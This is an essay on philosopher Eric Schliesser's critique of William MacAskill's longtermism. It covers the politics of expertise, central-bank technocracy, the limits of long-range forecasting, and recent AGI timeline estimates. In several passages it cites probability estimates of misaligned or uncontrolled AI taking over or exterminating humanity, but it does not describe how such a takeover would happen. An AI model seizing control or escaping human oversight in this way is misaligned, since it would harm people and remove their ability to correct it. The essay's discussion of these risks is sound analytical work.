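# Eric Schliesser on AI existential risk and the authority of experts

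## Who Schliesser is and what he was responding to

Eric Schliesser is a political philosopher and historian of philosophy. Mostly in blog posts, beginning in late 2022, he has criticised both longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, and the fear that advanced artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity. He asks who claims to know the far future, who authorised them to shape it, and whose money and interests promote their views. He seldom disputes that future people matter. This theme could fairly be called the politics of expertise, the study of how claims to special knowledge give people power over public decisions and who checks that power. He directs most of his criticism at *What We Owe the Future* (2022), by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill. He criticises AI risk arguments less, and his remarks about the book often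 don't concern AI.

Schliesser moved to Ghent in 2009 and later to the University of Amsterdam, where he has taught political theory. His scholarly work is on Adam Smith, David Hume, Isaac Newton and the philosophy of economics, and this training shows when he checks MacAskill's sources. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), for example, he reads the papers of an economist MacAskill cites on long-run growth.

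In a 2025 post on tariffs, Schliesser calls his own perspective "(skeptical) liberal", although readers often assume that anyone who complains about billionaires and AI companies is a socialist. On that liberal view, tariffs express mistrust of individuals' judgment and tilt politics towards the well-connected few. The complaint about the well-connected is a complaint about rent-seeking, which means gaining income through political favour or regulation rather than by producing something of value. Liberals have made it against protected industries since Adam Smith, and Schliesser also makes it against banks and AI companies. He also worries about offices that hold too many powers. In another 2025 post, he criticises the American presidency for making one person head of state, leader of the government, head of the administration and party leader.

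### The book and its vocabulary

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with money and careers. MacAskill, one of its founders, introduced it to the wider public as a kind of scientific philanthropy in his earlier book, *Doing Good Better*. The new book, as Wolfendale puts it in *The Weight of Forever*, extends the scope of the optimising. Longtermists pay particular attention to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Alice Crary, a philosopher and a much harsher critic than Schliesser, writes in *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy* (2026) that the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2002. She describes Bostrom as MacAskill's mentor and traces longtermism to the transhumanists of the 1990s, who hoped that technology would lift people out of the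 human condition.

Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, sets out the book's three premises: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives go better. MacAskill thinks none of this is very controversial. Democracy Journal's *The Long Long Long Run* grants him the first two premises without objection. The argument depends mostly on the third, since it requires someone to know which present actions will improve lives in the distant future, and then to act on that knowledge on everyone's behalf. Most of Schliesser's objections are to this third premise.

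MacAskill supports the third premise by comparing history to molten glass. Society can still take many shapes, but at some point it may cool and set. He wants to avoid one form of this, which he calls value lock-in, where one set of values becomes fixed for a very long time. Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, reads MacAskill's book as a plea to keep society open to change so that later generations, who will probably know better, can decide for themselves.

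In the book, MacAskill discusses AI mainly in connection with lock-in. He compares AI to writing, which let ideas influence society for thousands of years, and says AI could let them do so for millions. He has in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. A paper he relies on argues that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution built on such AI and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could pursue its agenda for millions of years. He also worries that AGI could take over from humans, and that rivals racing to build it first could neglect safety.

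The second route is more economic. MacAskill expects growth to slow as discoveries get harder and falling birth rates leave fewer people to make them. Machines that could do research would change that forecast. Schliesser prefers to think that these economic models led to the book's preoccupation with AI, though he says he cannot rule out other critics' explanation, which is the influence of Silicon Valley's values and donors. His reading is charitable, and was fairly unusual among critics in 2022.

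MacAskill is not a typical spokesman for people who fear AI. The journalist Kelsey Piper, reviewing his book *What We Owe The Future* for the magazine Asterisk, calls his views eccentric even within the movement he founded. A reader commenting on the forum post *For the inaugural edition of Asterisk* noted that MacAskill gives more weight than other longtermists to changing society's values and less to preventing extinction by AI. So an objection that defeats MacAskill's position on values may not apply to an AI researcher who only wants to avoid extinction in the next few decades. But the public encountered MacAskill's version of longtermism. His book made the New York Times bestseller list and the cover of Time, and Elon Musk praised it on Twitter.

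### The posts

Schliesser had written about a Twitter thread of MacAskill's and about the closing pages of *Reasons and Persons*, the 1984 book by Derek Parfit that shaped MacAskill's thinking. Several people told him that he ought to read MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, and he went on to write a series of six numbered posts about it. He published them from November 2022 to March 2023 on Crooked Timber, a group blog written mostly by academics. He also keeps his own blog, Digressions and Impressions.

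The series opens on 24 November 2022 with *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, which discusses a passage on extreme climate change. In that passage, MacAskill says that seven to ten degrees of warming would be a colossal injustice to poor tropical countries, but that he finds it hard to see how it could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation. Schliesser begins by praising MacAskill for asking interesting social questions, drawing on a wide range of history and writing engagingly. He also concedes that the book is meant to build a movement, so nobody should hold it to quite the standards of a journal article.

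He then says he will ignore all the good that effective altruism has done outside longtermism. "It's mostly wonderful stuff," he writes, "and no cynicism about it is warranted." He will also ignore MacAskill's association with Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX.

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange run by Bankman-Fried, a leading donor to effective altruist causes. It collapsed in November 2022 when customers tried to withdraw money it no longer had. Authorities arrested Bankman-Fried for fraud the following month, and a jury convicted him in 2023. MacAskill had close ties to FTX. *What We Owe the Past*, an essay in the journal Logos, recounts that he co-ran the FTX-financed Future Fund, which was meant to distribute between $100 million and $1 billion in one year to improve humanity's future.

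Schliesser keeps the first rule better than the second. He reminds longtermists, in the same sentence that sets FTX aside, that their community benefited directly from fraud, and he wonders how far "relentless mutual backscratching" between its intellectuals and Bankman-Fried made the fraud easier. He brings up FTX again in the fourth post. But none of his main arguments against the book depends on the scandal, so a reader who thinks FTX was one man's crime can still consider them.

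Two days later, Schliesser published *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, in which he writes more as a historian. MacAskill credits the abolition of slavery in good part to a small group of Quakers, and above all to Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century eccentric whose portrait he keeps beside his monitor. Schliesser objects that this account leaves out Toussaint Louverture, John Brown and Lincoln, and with them revolution, war and the compensation of slaveholders. He quotes MacAskill's answer that a full history would need its own book, and that the puzzle is why people who profited from slavery turned against it, since slave revolts are easy to explain. That is a reasonable way to choose a topic, but it works less well when MacAskill also uses Lay as a guide for people who want to change the world, because it gives them a theory of persuasion and hardly any theory of power.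 The post ends by charging that longtermists have appointed themselves legislators for the future, which became a central charge of the series.

The third post, of 5 December, deals with lock-in and the growth models. The fourth, *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that* (2023), appeared on 13 January. It discusses population ethics, the part of moral philosophy concerned with how to value changes in who is born and how many, and attacks the book's numerical estimates, including one for the arrival of AGI.

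Then he paused, and in the sixth post, *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), dated 3 March, he explains that his remaining objections concerned either genuine uncertainty or disputes about the foundations of ethics that specialists already knew. He had also grown uneasy that longtermists did not seem to grasp why they provoked such hostility and kept replying that their critics had misunderstood them. So he used the last post to explain the hostility, which he traces to people's fear of being drawn into ends that their conscience rejects.

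Schliesser makes AI his main subject only in *Counterfeit digital persons* (10 June 2023). There he takes up a warning by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, his former teacher, about software that passes for a person, and contrasts it with the better-funded alarm about extinction. His 2025 posts at Crooked Timber are mostly about American politics and universities. One from that July, about corruption rather than AI, returns to the subject of money and intellectual influence. It describes how the financier Jeffrey Epstein made himself useful to scientists and politicians by brokering attention among them.

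### What happens when experts take over

The day before the fourth part of the series, Schliesser published *Central Banking is too Important to be De-Politicized* (2023), a post about *The Fed Unbound*, a book on the American central bank by Lev Menand, a lawyer and former Treasury official. Though its subject is different, the post explains much about the series. It is Schliesser's clearest account of technocracy, which means rule by technical experts or the delegation of political decisions to them.

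After the inflation of the 1970s, many governments made their central banks independent. Schliesser identifies three aims: to stop politicians from cutting interest rates to win elections, to keep well-connected groups from using the bank's money for themselves, and to hand monetary policy to experts so that it would no longer be an electoral issue. He allows that this worked in some respects, but he objects to the side effects of the third aim. Politicians who can always shift responsibility to the central bank have no reason to learn about monetary policy, so they stop learning, and political debate drifts towards cultural questions. Meanwhile, the bank can act fast because its actions don't require a vote, so it is given the job of handling crises. After enough crises, central bankers have acquired a range of tasks that no legislature deliberately gave them, with greening the economy among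 the latest. They answer to few people, and they have, in Schliesser's phrase, "deep enough pockets to make mistakes without having to learn from them".

He also thinks the costs are unequal. Following Menand, he argues that when central banks rescue shadow banks (firms that do much of what banks do outside the rules for banks), they encourage more shadow banking, whose owners keep the profits while the public is liable for the losses. He expects that if respectable politicians won't discuss these problems, conspiracy theorists and populists will, and will benefit at the next crash.

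The description of mission creep holds up well, and people closer to the institutions say similar things. Paul Tucker, a former central banker, recalls in *On Central Bank Independence* that around 2018 and 2019 technocrats were embracing calls to steer credit towards climate change, inequality and productivity. *The price of expertise*, published in The Argument, reports work by the political economist Gabriele Gratton that reaches much the same conclusion about the populist backlash: shielding experts' preferred policies from voters has created the conditions for revolt.

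Schliesser's claim that independent central banks cause lazy politics is shakier. One commenter under his post replied that the American legislature gives up its responsibilities in every area, not only central banking. If so, independent central banks may be more a symptom of lazy politics than its cause. Another pointed to Greece, where the central bankers held back their support and workers suffered badly. Schliesser cites slow growth, bailouts and the return of inflation under independent banks, but he does not compare this record with what politicians would have done in charge of the same banks. The safest part of his claim is the more modest idea that delegation changes the people who delegate, and that a public that has handed over a subject will find it hard to take it back.

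Despite these criticisms, Schliesser wants governments to take expert testimony before they write laws on AI. In a February 2025 post on the administrative state, he notes that the parliamentary reports of nineteenth-century Britain were objective enough for Karl Marx to use against property, even though propertied men produced them for a propertied parliament. He also doesn't expect voters to master monetary policy. In the Dennett post, he rejects the idea that liberal democracy rests on the informed consent of the governed, and relies on parties, the press, interest groups, academics and civil servants to make up together for what each citizen does not know. He is concerned about an expert body that is no longer part of this network.

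His scholarly work puts part of the duty on the experts. In *Private Epistemic Virtue, Public Vices*, a chapter on moral responsibility in the policy sciences, Merel Lefevere and Schliesser (2014) discuss a familiar excuse that advisers give when a policy goes wrong, which is that everybody in the field believed the same thing. They treat this as a sign of collective negligence. A scientific community may do good science by its own standards and still bear moral responsibility for harms that none of its members foresaw, if those harms follow from advice its members gave. Lefevere and Schliesser worry that a field which sets its own standards can end up merely confirming itself, and that unanimity breeds overconfidence. They argue that a field that wants influence over policy should actively keep rival approaches alive, a standard that much respectable economics would fail. This view also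 helps to explain why the mutual backscratching among longtermists bothered Schliesser enough to make an exception to his own ground rule.

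## Whether forecasts of advanced AI carry the authority of expertise

Lefevere and Schliesser's demand that a field keep rival approaches alive is a demand on experts. Schliesser doubts that people who forecast the distant future have expertise of that kind, and he gives his reasons in the third and fourth posts on MacAskill's book. He never numbers his premises, but the argument goes roughly like this:

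1. Anyone who wants to steer the far future needs to know how likely various outcomes are.
2. For many of these outcomes, nobody has a scientific basis for any probability.
3. MacAskill gives probabilities anyway, and when he brings up uncertainty it is nearly always as a reason for more concern.
4. So his probabilities don't deserve the deference that people owe to experts.

A reader could accept this argument and still expect AGI soon, because it only concerns how much weight a forecast gains from the forecaster's standing.

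The second premise comes from John Maynard Keynes. He wrote in 1937 that "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" about matters such as the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years or the position of private wealth owners in 1970. This is often called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, and it differs from the uncertainty in roulette, where a player can calculate the odds. Schliesser grants that forecasters have better tools today and might be able to predict the copper price, but he thinks Keynes was broadly right. He adds that even the present is hard to assess. When a journalist asked the philosopher Peter Singer what the collapse of FTX meant for the practice of taking a well-paid job in order to donate, Singer said the total balance sheet was very hard to work out.

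For the third premise, Schliesser turns to a passage where MacAskill writes that "uncertainty cuts both ways", so AGI might come sooner than people expect. MacAskill concludes that nobody could reasonably put the chance of AGI within fifty years below 10 percent. Schliesser thinks MacAskill treats uncertainty here as permission to posit whatever estimates he likes, without even the usual proviso that other things stay equal. He quotes Itai Sher, a more sympathetic critic, who finds "too many heroic assumptions" in MacAskill's book.

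This premise is somewhat unfair to MacAskill. He gives 10 percent as a minimum, not a best guess. In an endnote he puts the chance that misaligned AI takes over this century at only about 3 percent, and he considers economic stagnation the most likely path, at 35 percent. The forecaster Eli Lifland complained in *My take on What We Owe the Future* (elifland 2022) that the AI figures were much too low. MacAskill also admits that someone in 1500 who wanted to improve our century would have had little idea what to do, and he recommends preparations that look useful across many futures. Stein calls the book, at its best, "an exercise in not knowing". MacAskill sometimes treats uncertainty as a reason for modesty, though not in the passage on AGI.

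### Three borrowed supports

MacAskill's forecast of stagnation depends on growth economics, especially the work of the Stanford economist Chad Jones. Jones builds on the Solow-Swan model of the 1950s. In that model each extra machine adds less output than the one before, so in the long run living standards rise only as fast as technology improves. Jones adds that technology improves through new ideas, and that a larger population produces more of them because it has more researchers. If the population shrinks, growth gradually stops.

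Schliesser read Jones's 2020 article on this and found a warning that the results "are not a forecast". Jones wanted to draw attention to a neglected possibility, and he lists ways the world might escape it. AI could sustain the flow of new ideas with fewer people, medicine could reduce the death rate to zero, or evolution could favour groups that have many children. Such a scenario shows what follows if certain assumptions hold. A forecaster also has to claim that they will hold, as MacAskill does when he puts the chance of stagnation at 35 percent.

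Schliesser also disputes one of the assumptions. MacAskill imagines a depopulated future in which the world produces about as much innovation as Switzerland does today. Schliesser asks what would happen if most of the world's people had a Swiss education, which would create many more researchers. He suspects the question doesn't come up because, in the Solow-Swan model, the gain would be a one-off. He also sees no reason why a future leap in productivity should have the same causes as the scientific and industrial revolutions. Within the movement, elifland has a similar doubt. He argues that research gets harder within a paradigm, but that a new paradigm makes easy discoveries possible again. He puts the probability of stagnation this century at 5 percent.

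The second support is "AGI and Lock-in", by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, the paper behind the claim that AI could lock in a society's values for millions of years. Forethought's *Carl Shulman* page dates it to 8 October 2022, after the book came out, so MacAskill presumably worked from a draft. Schliesser treats the paper's sentence about the great powers jointly founding an institution that could then last as a key premise. He replies that the argument then needs something close to world peace, among great powers that are also coping with climate change.

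But Finnveden and his co-authors claim in that sentence only that the institution could last if the powers agreed. They don't claim there that the powers will agree, or that lock-in is impossible without agreement. Schliesser notes in the same post that most of MacAskill's historical examples of lasting lock-in came from conquest, which needs no agreement.

MacAskill has since described other routes. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, the research group where he now works, he describes a single dominant power (a country, company or alliance) that writes a constitution, trains an AGI to enforce it, and puts that AGI in charge of the police and the army. The power also stores copies of the system in several places and periodically reloads the original to check that later versions haven't drifted. Without a dominant power, one country could do this at home, or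 two rivals could sign a treaty that AGI enforces, provided each could verify the other's military AI. The argument therefore doesn't need world peace, but it does need a good deal besides AGI, including reliable control of the AGI's goals. We can infer very little about the chance of meeting all these conditions from a 10 percent chance of AGI.

Schliesser's third charge is "epistemic trespassing", the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's term for passing judgement in fields where one lacks competence. Schliesser says that MacAskill treats technology as the cause of lock-in, but draws on economists who study productivity and ignores the scholars who study how technology and values shape each other. Schliesser thinks this omission undermines the comparison between AI and writing. Writing preserved old ideas, but it also produced a great many new and competing ones, so it isn't obvious that a powerful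 technology makes values more uniform.

The charge works well there, because MacAskill neglected a relevant field. It works less well against forecasts of AGI, since no single discipline covers that question. Computer scientists know the systems and economists know something about investment and growth, so anyone who combines such knowledge has to trespass outside their own field. Schliesser, a historian of philosophy, does so too when he assesses growth models, using a reference supplied by the economist John Quiggin. A claim made outside one's field can still be true, but MacAskill's credentials in moral philosophy add no support to his AGI estimate, and Schliesser's conclusion requires only this.

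### Fifty years and a million years

Schliesser says that small modelling mistakes matter more as the forecast gets longer. To illustrate, suppose one economist expects growth of 1 percent a year and another expects 2 percent. After t years their forecasts differ by a factor of (1.02/1.01)^t. After 50 years that factor is about 1.6, an error most governments could tolerate. After 1,000 years it is about 19,000. After a million years it has more than 4,000 digits, and neither forecast is meaningful.

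A similar problem affects MacAskill's estimate of how long stagnation might last. He writes that even with a 90 percent chance of a couple of centuries and only a 10 percent chance of ten thousand years, the expected length is over a thousand years. The arithmetic is correct (0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,180), but 1,000 of those years come from the 10 percent chance, and nobody has any data about ten-thousand-year stagnations. If that chance is 2 percent instead, the expected length drops to about 400 years, and elifland puts it below 2 percent.

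MacAskill replies that not everything compounds. Extinction in 2100 is still extinction a million years later, and a regime that nobody can overthrow would also persist. In the 2025 essay he compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always ends with the ball in one slot. This is a fair answer to the growth arithmetic, but a person who knows that the ball will settle still doesn't know which slot it will settle in, or whether a nudge today will send it to a better one. MacAskill needs that knowledge to recommend anything.

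MacAskill gives bolder numbers in the same essay than in the book. If all life on Earth died out or higher intelligence never evolved again, he thinks there is around a 50 percent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos. He also expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. Forethought presents these as MacAskill's personal views, and he hedges them, but it's hard to see what evidence would move someone from a third to a half. Piper is closer to MacAskill's movement than Schliesser is, but she still wasn't convinced that any proposal in the book would matter on cosmic timescales. Her reason is that even simple charitable programmes often fail, and that teams of researchers needed years of trials to find out which ones work.

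These problems affect a forecast of AGI within fifty years much less. The forecast concerns one technology, which companies are building now, and people can check the intermediate steps.

### Deciding without good odds

One answer to Keynes is that people have to act even when they can't calculate the probabilities. A British minister who agreed with him in 1937 that the prospect of war was uncertain still had to decide whether to buy fighter planes, and war came two years later. Suppose that facing a war without the planes would be 50 times as bad as paying for them. A minister who weighs expected losses should then buy them if he thinks the chance of war is above 1 in 50. If he refuses, he is acting as though the chance is lower, whatever he says about calculable probabilities. He is still making a judgement about the chance of war if he doesn't state a number, but others will find it harder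 to inspect.

Defenders of Keynes can reply that the minister may follow another rule, such as preparing for the worst case he can afford to prepare for, in which case his choice doesn't reveal any single probability. More importantly, people don't become good at guessing because they have to guess, so the need to act justifies writing numbers down but doesn't show that the public should defer to whoever wrote them.

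Some forecasts are also easier than others. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whom elifland quotes, imagines a sceptic in 1960 who argues that because experts had disagreed over battleships and aircraft carriers, nobody should be too sure computers will have military uses. The military usefulness of computers was easy to predict, unlike the answer to the battleship question, and Kokotajlo thinks the usefulness of advanced AI is easy to predict too.

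The philosopher Huw Price, who used to help run two Cambridge centres on existential risk and the future of AI, has a different reply, though he wrote *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) in response to an editorial in *Nature*, not to Schliesser. He argues that the greater the possible damage, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Hospitals accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so harmful. For AI that might kill everyone, he suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. People therefore need to be extremely confident to set the danger aside, but not to investigate it.

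Price's argument doesn't depend on a precise probability, so Knightian uncertainty doesn't defeat it. If anything, the uncertainty counts against confident dismissal, including Schliesser's own remark that extinction by AGI is far-fetched, because an estimate of one in ten million would have no more basis than an estimate of 10 percent.

The principle supports taking a risk seriously but offers much less guidance on what to do next. A reader commenting under Schliesser's third post pointed out that uncontrolled superintelligent AI might exterminate humanity, while AI under tight human control might give North Korea a weapon that could do the same. Both dangers meet a low threshold for concern, but they call for opposite policies. And if the stakes include millions of years of future life, almost any scenario meets that threshold.

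Price also tells decision makers to listen to experts, "insofar as you can tell who they are". His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. The engineers worked for the company that supplied those seals, so their expertise was obvious. Price admits that the link between scientists and the danger is much less direct with AGI.

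### How far informed people disagree

If forecasting AI catastrophe were an established expertise, we would expect careful people with the same evidence to make fairly similar forecasts. In spring 2023, eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks testing this. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-range questions. The worried group were specialists recommended by a funder's staff and the effective altruism community. The participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and tried to identify possible events before 2030 that would change their minds.

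At the start, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.1 percent. At the end the estimates were 20 percent and 0.12 percent, still more than 150 times apart. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement. They started from different views of the world. The sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought of the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. One of the best near-term tests they found would close only about 5 percent of the gap.

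These results, published in 2024, are dated because AI has advanced enormously since. They still support Schliesser on extinction, because neither side could show the other a method that settled the matter. They also support Price, because many of the sceptics found even their own low figures worryingly high, and one thought that a 1 percent chance of most people dying called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance.

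More recent figures come from a February 2026 survey of leaders and thinkers in AI safety who were due to attend a summit on existential risk that year. Fifty-nine of them gave publishable answers on the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with a median of 25 percent and a range of 5 to 95 percent. The organisers had invited people who already thought the danger was worth devoting a career to, so the median reflects the beliefs of that community, not of AI researchers in general. The spread is more informative, because even people selected for their concern disagreed about whether catastrophe was unlikely or nearly certain.

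elifland reached his 35 percent estimate for an AI takeover this century by multiplying six probability judgements, from whether dangerous systems will be feasible (80 percent) to whether losing control to them would be an existential catastrophe (95 percent). Lowering each of the six by ten percentage points reduces the result to about 16 percent. He says that on further reflection he could end up anywhere between 10 and 90 percent. Giving the steps and the range is honest, and it lets a critic attack a particular step, but it also shows that the final figure should carry little weight.

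### The 10 percent figure in late 2026

MacAskill's estimate of at least a 10 percent chance of AGI within fifty years, by 2072, now looks very cautious. In the February 2026 survey, the median respondent gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2033. MacAskill has reoriented his work around AGI, a change he discussed with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to effective altruists. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he estimates a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, will start within ten years.

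Lifland now works with Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to an estimate by the AI evaluation group METR that the company Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Even a third of the lower figure, which covers less than fourteen months, would exceed MacAskill's minimum for fifty years.

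Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is less confident, and puts the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He also warns that when progress accelerates, small differences in the rate can move the date a great deal, which is the same growth arithmetic over a shorter period. But he thinks it is a clear mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 no real chance. The 10 percent figure was probably the worst number in the book for Schliesser to choose as an example of unfounded confidence.

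He would find more support in how often the forecasters change their minds. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that Kokotajlo's median year for AGI moved from 2027 to 2028 and then to the end of 2029, all within 2025. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later they abandoned those dates. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 percent chance to the speed-up they now infer from METR's report. Their predicted year is not settled knowledge, but all these dates fall decades before 2072, so an error of several years in either direction would not refute MacAskill's lower bound.

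These forecasters also publish predictions that others can check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared their scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened and found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. Weather forecasters and doctors earn trust through this kind of feedback. AI forecasters can get it every few months, though nobody can get it for a prediction about the next million years.

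## Who may decide the long-run future

A forecaster with a perfect record would still have no right to choose the future for everybody else, so Schliesser's complaint about authority doesn't depend on how well anyone can predict AGI. Schliesser makes it in the last lines of his second post, and he is talking about MacAskill's book as a whole, not about AI in particular. MacAskill, he says, never explains who gave longtermists the right "to act as the philosophical legislators of much of the future". The argument behind this has roughly four steps:

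1. MacAskill is building a movement that aims to shape the values people will live by for a very long time.
2. Neither living people nor future people have authorised the movement to do this.
3. Good intentions don't make up for the missing authority.
4. So the movement claims a power over others that it has no right to.

MacAskill could accept most of this. His book openly aims to build a movement, as Schliesser concedes, and MacAskill writes that "the key issue is which values will guide the future", but nobody voted for the movement. Schliesser calls MacAskill's intentions noble but irrelevant in a consequentialist framework, which judges acts by their results. That objection only works against consequentialists, but even outside their framework good intentions don't replace consent, just as a surgeon with excellent motives still needs the patient's permission.

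The weakest part of Schliesser's argument is the step from wanting to shape values to holding power over people. Parents, novelists and bishops all try to shape lasting values without a mandate. The charge reminded one commenter of Shelley's description of poets as "unacknowledged legislators". A society that required authorisation before anyone could argue about the distant future would not be free, and Schliesser, a liberal, doesn't want such a society. He also says in the sixth post that MacAskill isn't proposing anything "illegal or untoward". So he needs some further reason to think that longtermists are doing, or will soon do, more than argue.

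### Benjamin Lay and Parliament

MacAskill uses the abolitionist Benjamin Lay as his model of how a few unelected people can change the world's values for good. His slogan for such people is "Revolutionary beliefs; cooperative behaviour." Schliesser complains that MacAskill's account of abolition leaves out revolutionaries and politicians, and that the Haitian revolution appears mostly in the endnotes, without explanation. MacAskill also passes over the many cultures that did without slavery, and Adam Smith, who Schliesser thinks almost certainly influenced the abolitionist politician William Wilberforce. These omissions make slavery seem universal until some Quakers objected to it, and make moral progress look like a modern product of small movements.

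A commenter under the post granted that moral entrepreneurs like Lay aren't sufficient, but asked whether they are ever necessary. MacAskill only needs the answer to be yes. Lay is also an awkward case for Schliesser, because he had no mandate from slaveholders or anyone else, and hardly anybody now thinks he needed one. If people needed consent before trying to change lasting values, the early abolitionists would have had to keep quiet.

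But Lay only protested and wrote. He died in 1759, and Parliament didn't ban Britain's slave trade until 1807. In Haiti enslaved people won their freedom by force, and in the United States it took a civil war. Other people turned the moral conviction into binding rules, through a legislature or by fighting. Questions of authority arise at this stage, which MacAskill's account mostly leaves out. Lay's example supports the longtermists' right to argue, but it is little help in deciding who may act on the argument.

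### Keeping the future open

Most of MacAskill's historical examples of lock-in came from conquest. Schliesser concludes from this that lock-in is generally the project of "team evil", meaning imperialists, colonialists and religious monopolists, and that decent people should not join that team. This moral objection is serious, because whoever locks in a set of values takes away later people's power to revise it, and the people who have managed this in the past mostly used violence.

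But it is mostly wrong as a description of MacAskill. He says that if lock-in is coming anyway, we should push for open-minded values, but that removing the risk of lock-in would be better still. That would avoid entrenching flawed values and give rivals less reason to race for control of AGI. Other longtermists have similar hopes. In *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, a reply to a different critic, Haydn Belfield points to Toby Ord's proposed "Long Reflection", a period in which humanity would decide what to do with its potential. If humanity then chose never to leave Earth or alter human nature, longtermists wouldn't necessarily count that as a failure.

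But keeping the future open also takes power. Somebody would have to stop any government or company that tried to lock in its values and, during a Long Reflection, restrain people who wanted to settle space or enhance their children before it was over. MacAskill doesn't say who would do this. Schliesser remarks in a footnote that MacAskill is effectively describing a state of nature, the philosophers' term for life without a common authority. The classic way out, since Hobbes, is a sovereign. MacAskill distrusts world government because it might make values uniform, and he praises military rivalry for the technology it produces, although two chapters earlier he warns that war between great powers might end in extinction.

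MacAskill's neglect of institutions weakens his argument here. His example of a culture that was still open to change is China during the Hundred Schools of Thought. Schliesser, who teaches the period, always tells his students that it is also known as the Warring States period, when no empire was strong enough to impose one philosophy. He also mentions sources of variety other than permanent war. Max Weber thought it came from an advanced division of labour, and Plato from the freedom of democratic life. Someone who fears rigidity ought to study which of these arrangements work, but MacAskill looks mainly to technology and so has less reason to do this. Schliesser admits that MacAskill mentions institutional design on one page, but thinks it plays no part in the argument.

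*What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a sympathetic review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, similarly notes that MacAskill doesn't directly address which social, economic and political changes produced the huge rise in human well-being. The review credits free speech, free markets, property rights, tolerance and the rule of law. By contrast, Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, cite pages 99 to 102 of MacAskill's book in support of institutions that experiment and learn. Schliesser read some of the same pages and found a call for more "cultural and intellectual diversity" and one political experiment that MacAskill approves of, Deng Xiaoping's charter cities. MacAskill probably has the right aim there but little mechanism for achieving it.

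### Governments and other people's children

In his fourth post, Schliesser worries about coercion. MacAskill favours having more children, because they grow up to pay taxes, build infrastructure and think of new ideas, and because a good enough life is good for the child. He also encourages readers to vote and become politically active. Schliesser asks what happens if those readers succeed and a government adopts a population goal. MacAskill rules out limiting contraception or banning abortion. Schliesser replies that a government could still favour children with desirable traits, or the parents likely to produce them, and that some IVF policies already take account of parents' "risk factors". He suspects that MacAskill is "strategically, even wisely, silent" about the rest.

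An argument from silence could be used against almost anyone. A commenter called engels objected that environmental ethics is just as concerned with what other people consume, and that governments can rightly act where private choices affect others. The commenter also quoted MacAskill's statement that effective altruism, unlike utilitarianism, doesn't tell people to do good "no matter what the means". *Noticing the skulls longtermism edition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers the related charge that longtermists carry on the racism of earlier utopians. It points to longtermists' motives, their admitted uncertainty and their willingness to talk to critics.

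None of this limits how far a government may go. Another commenter, roger gathmann, cited the historian Mark Mazower on Europe between the wars, when anxiety about falling birth rates went along with increasingly strict bans on abortion and birth control. Mussolini wanted big families, but Italy's birth rate started falling anyway. If mild measures fail, a government committed to a target has a reason to try harsher ones. MacAskill's rule forbids the worst of them, and Schliesser gives him too little credit for it. But the rule doesn't forbid a bonus paid only to favoured parents, which even engels calls eugenicist. This is a real gap, but in a popular book it isn't evidence of a hidden plan.

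### The Kukathas diagnosis

In the sixth post, Schliesser begins his explanation of the hostility to longtermists with the political theorist Chandran Kukathas. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Kukathas argues that people's basic interest is in "not being forced to embrace, or become implicated, in ends we find repugnant". He thinks that having to act against conscience is the worst fate a person can suffer, though Schliesser needs only the weaker claim that it is very bad. Schliesser then says that MacAskill is bound to promote some ends that many people find repugnant, such as human enhancement and "liberal eugenics". He argues that these people will expect to be drawn in and will feel that MacAskill hasn't noticed them.

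In his defence, MacAskill says he wants to preserve a plurality of values. Schliesser says this is different from accepting that deep moral disagreement will last, which means tolerating people who are closed-minded and dislike moral risk. An Amish village might suit MacAskill's exploratory society as one more experiment in living, but the Amish don't regard themselves as an experiment and may want nothing to do with a society that sees them that way.

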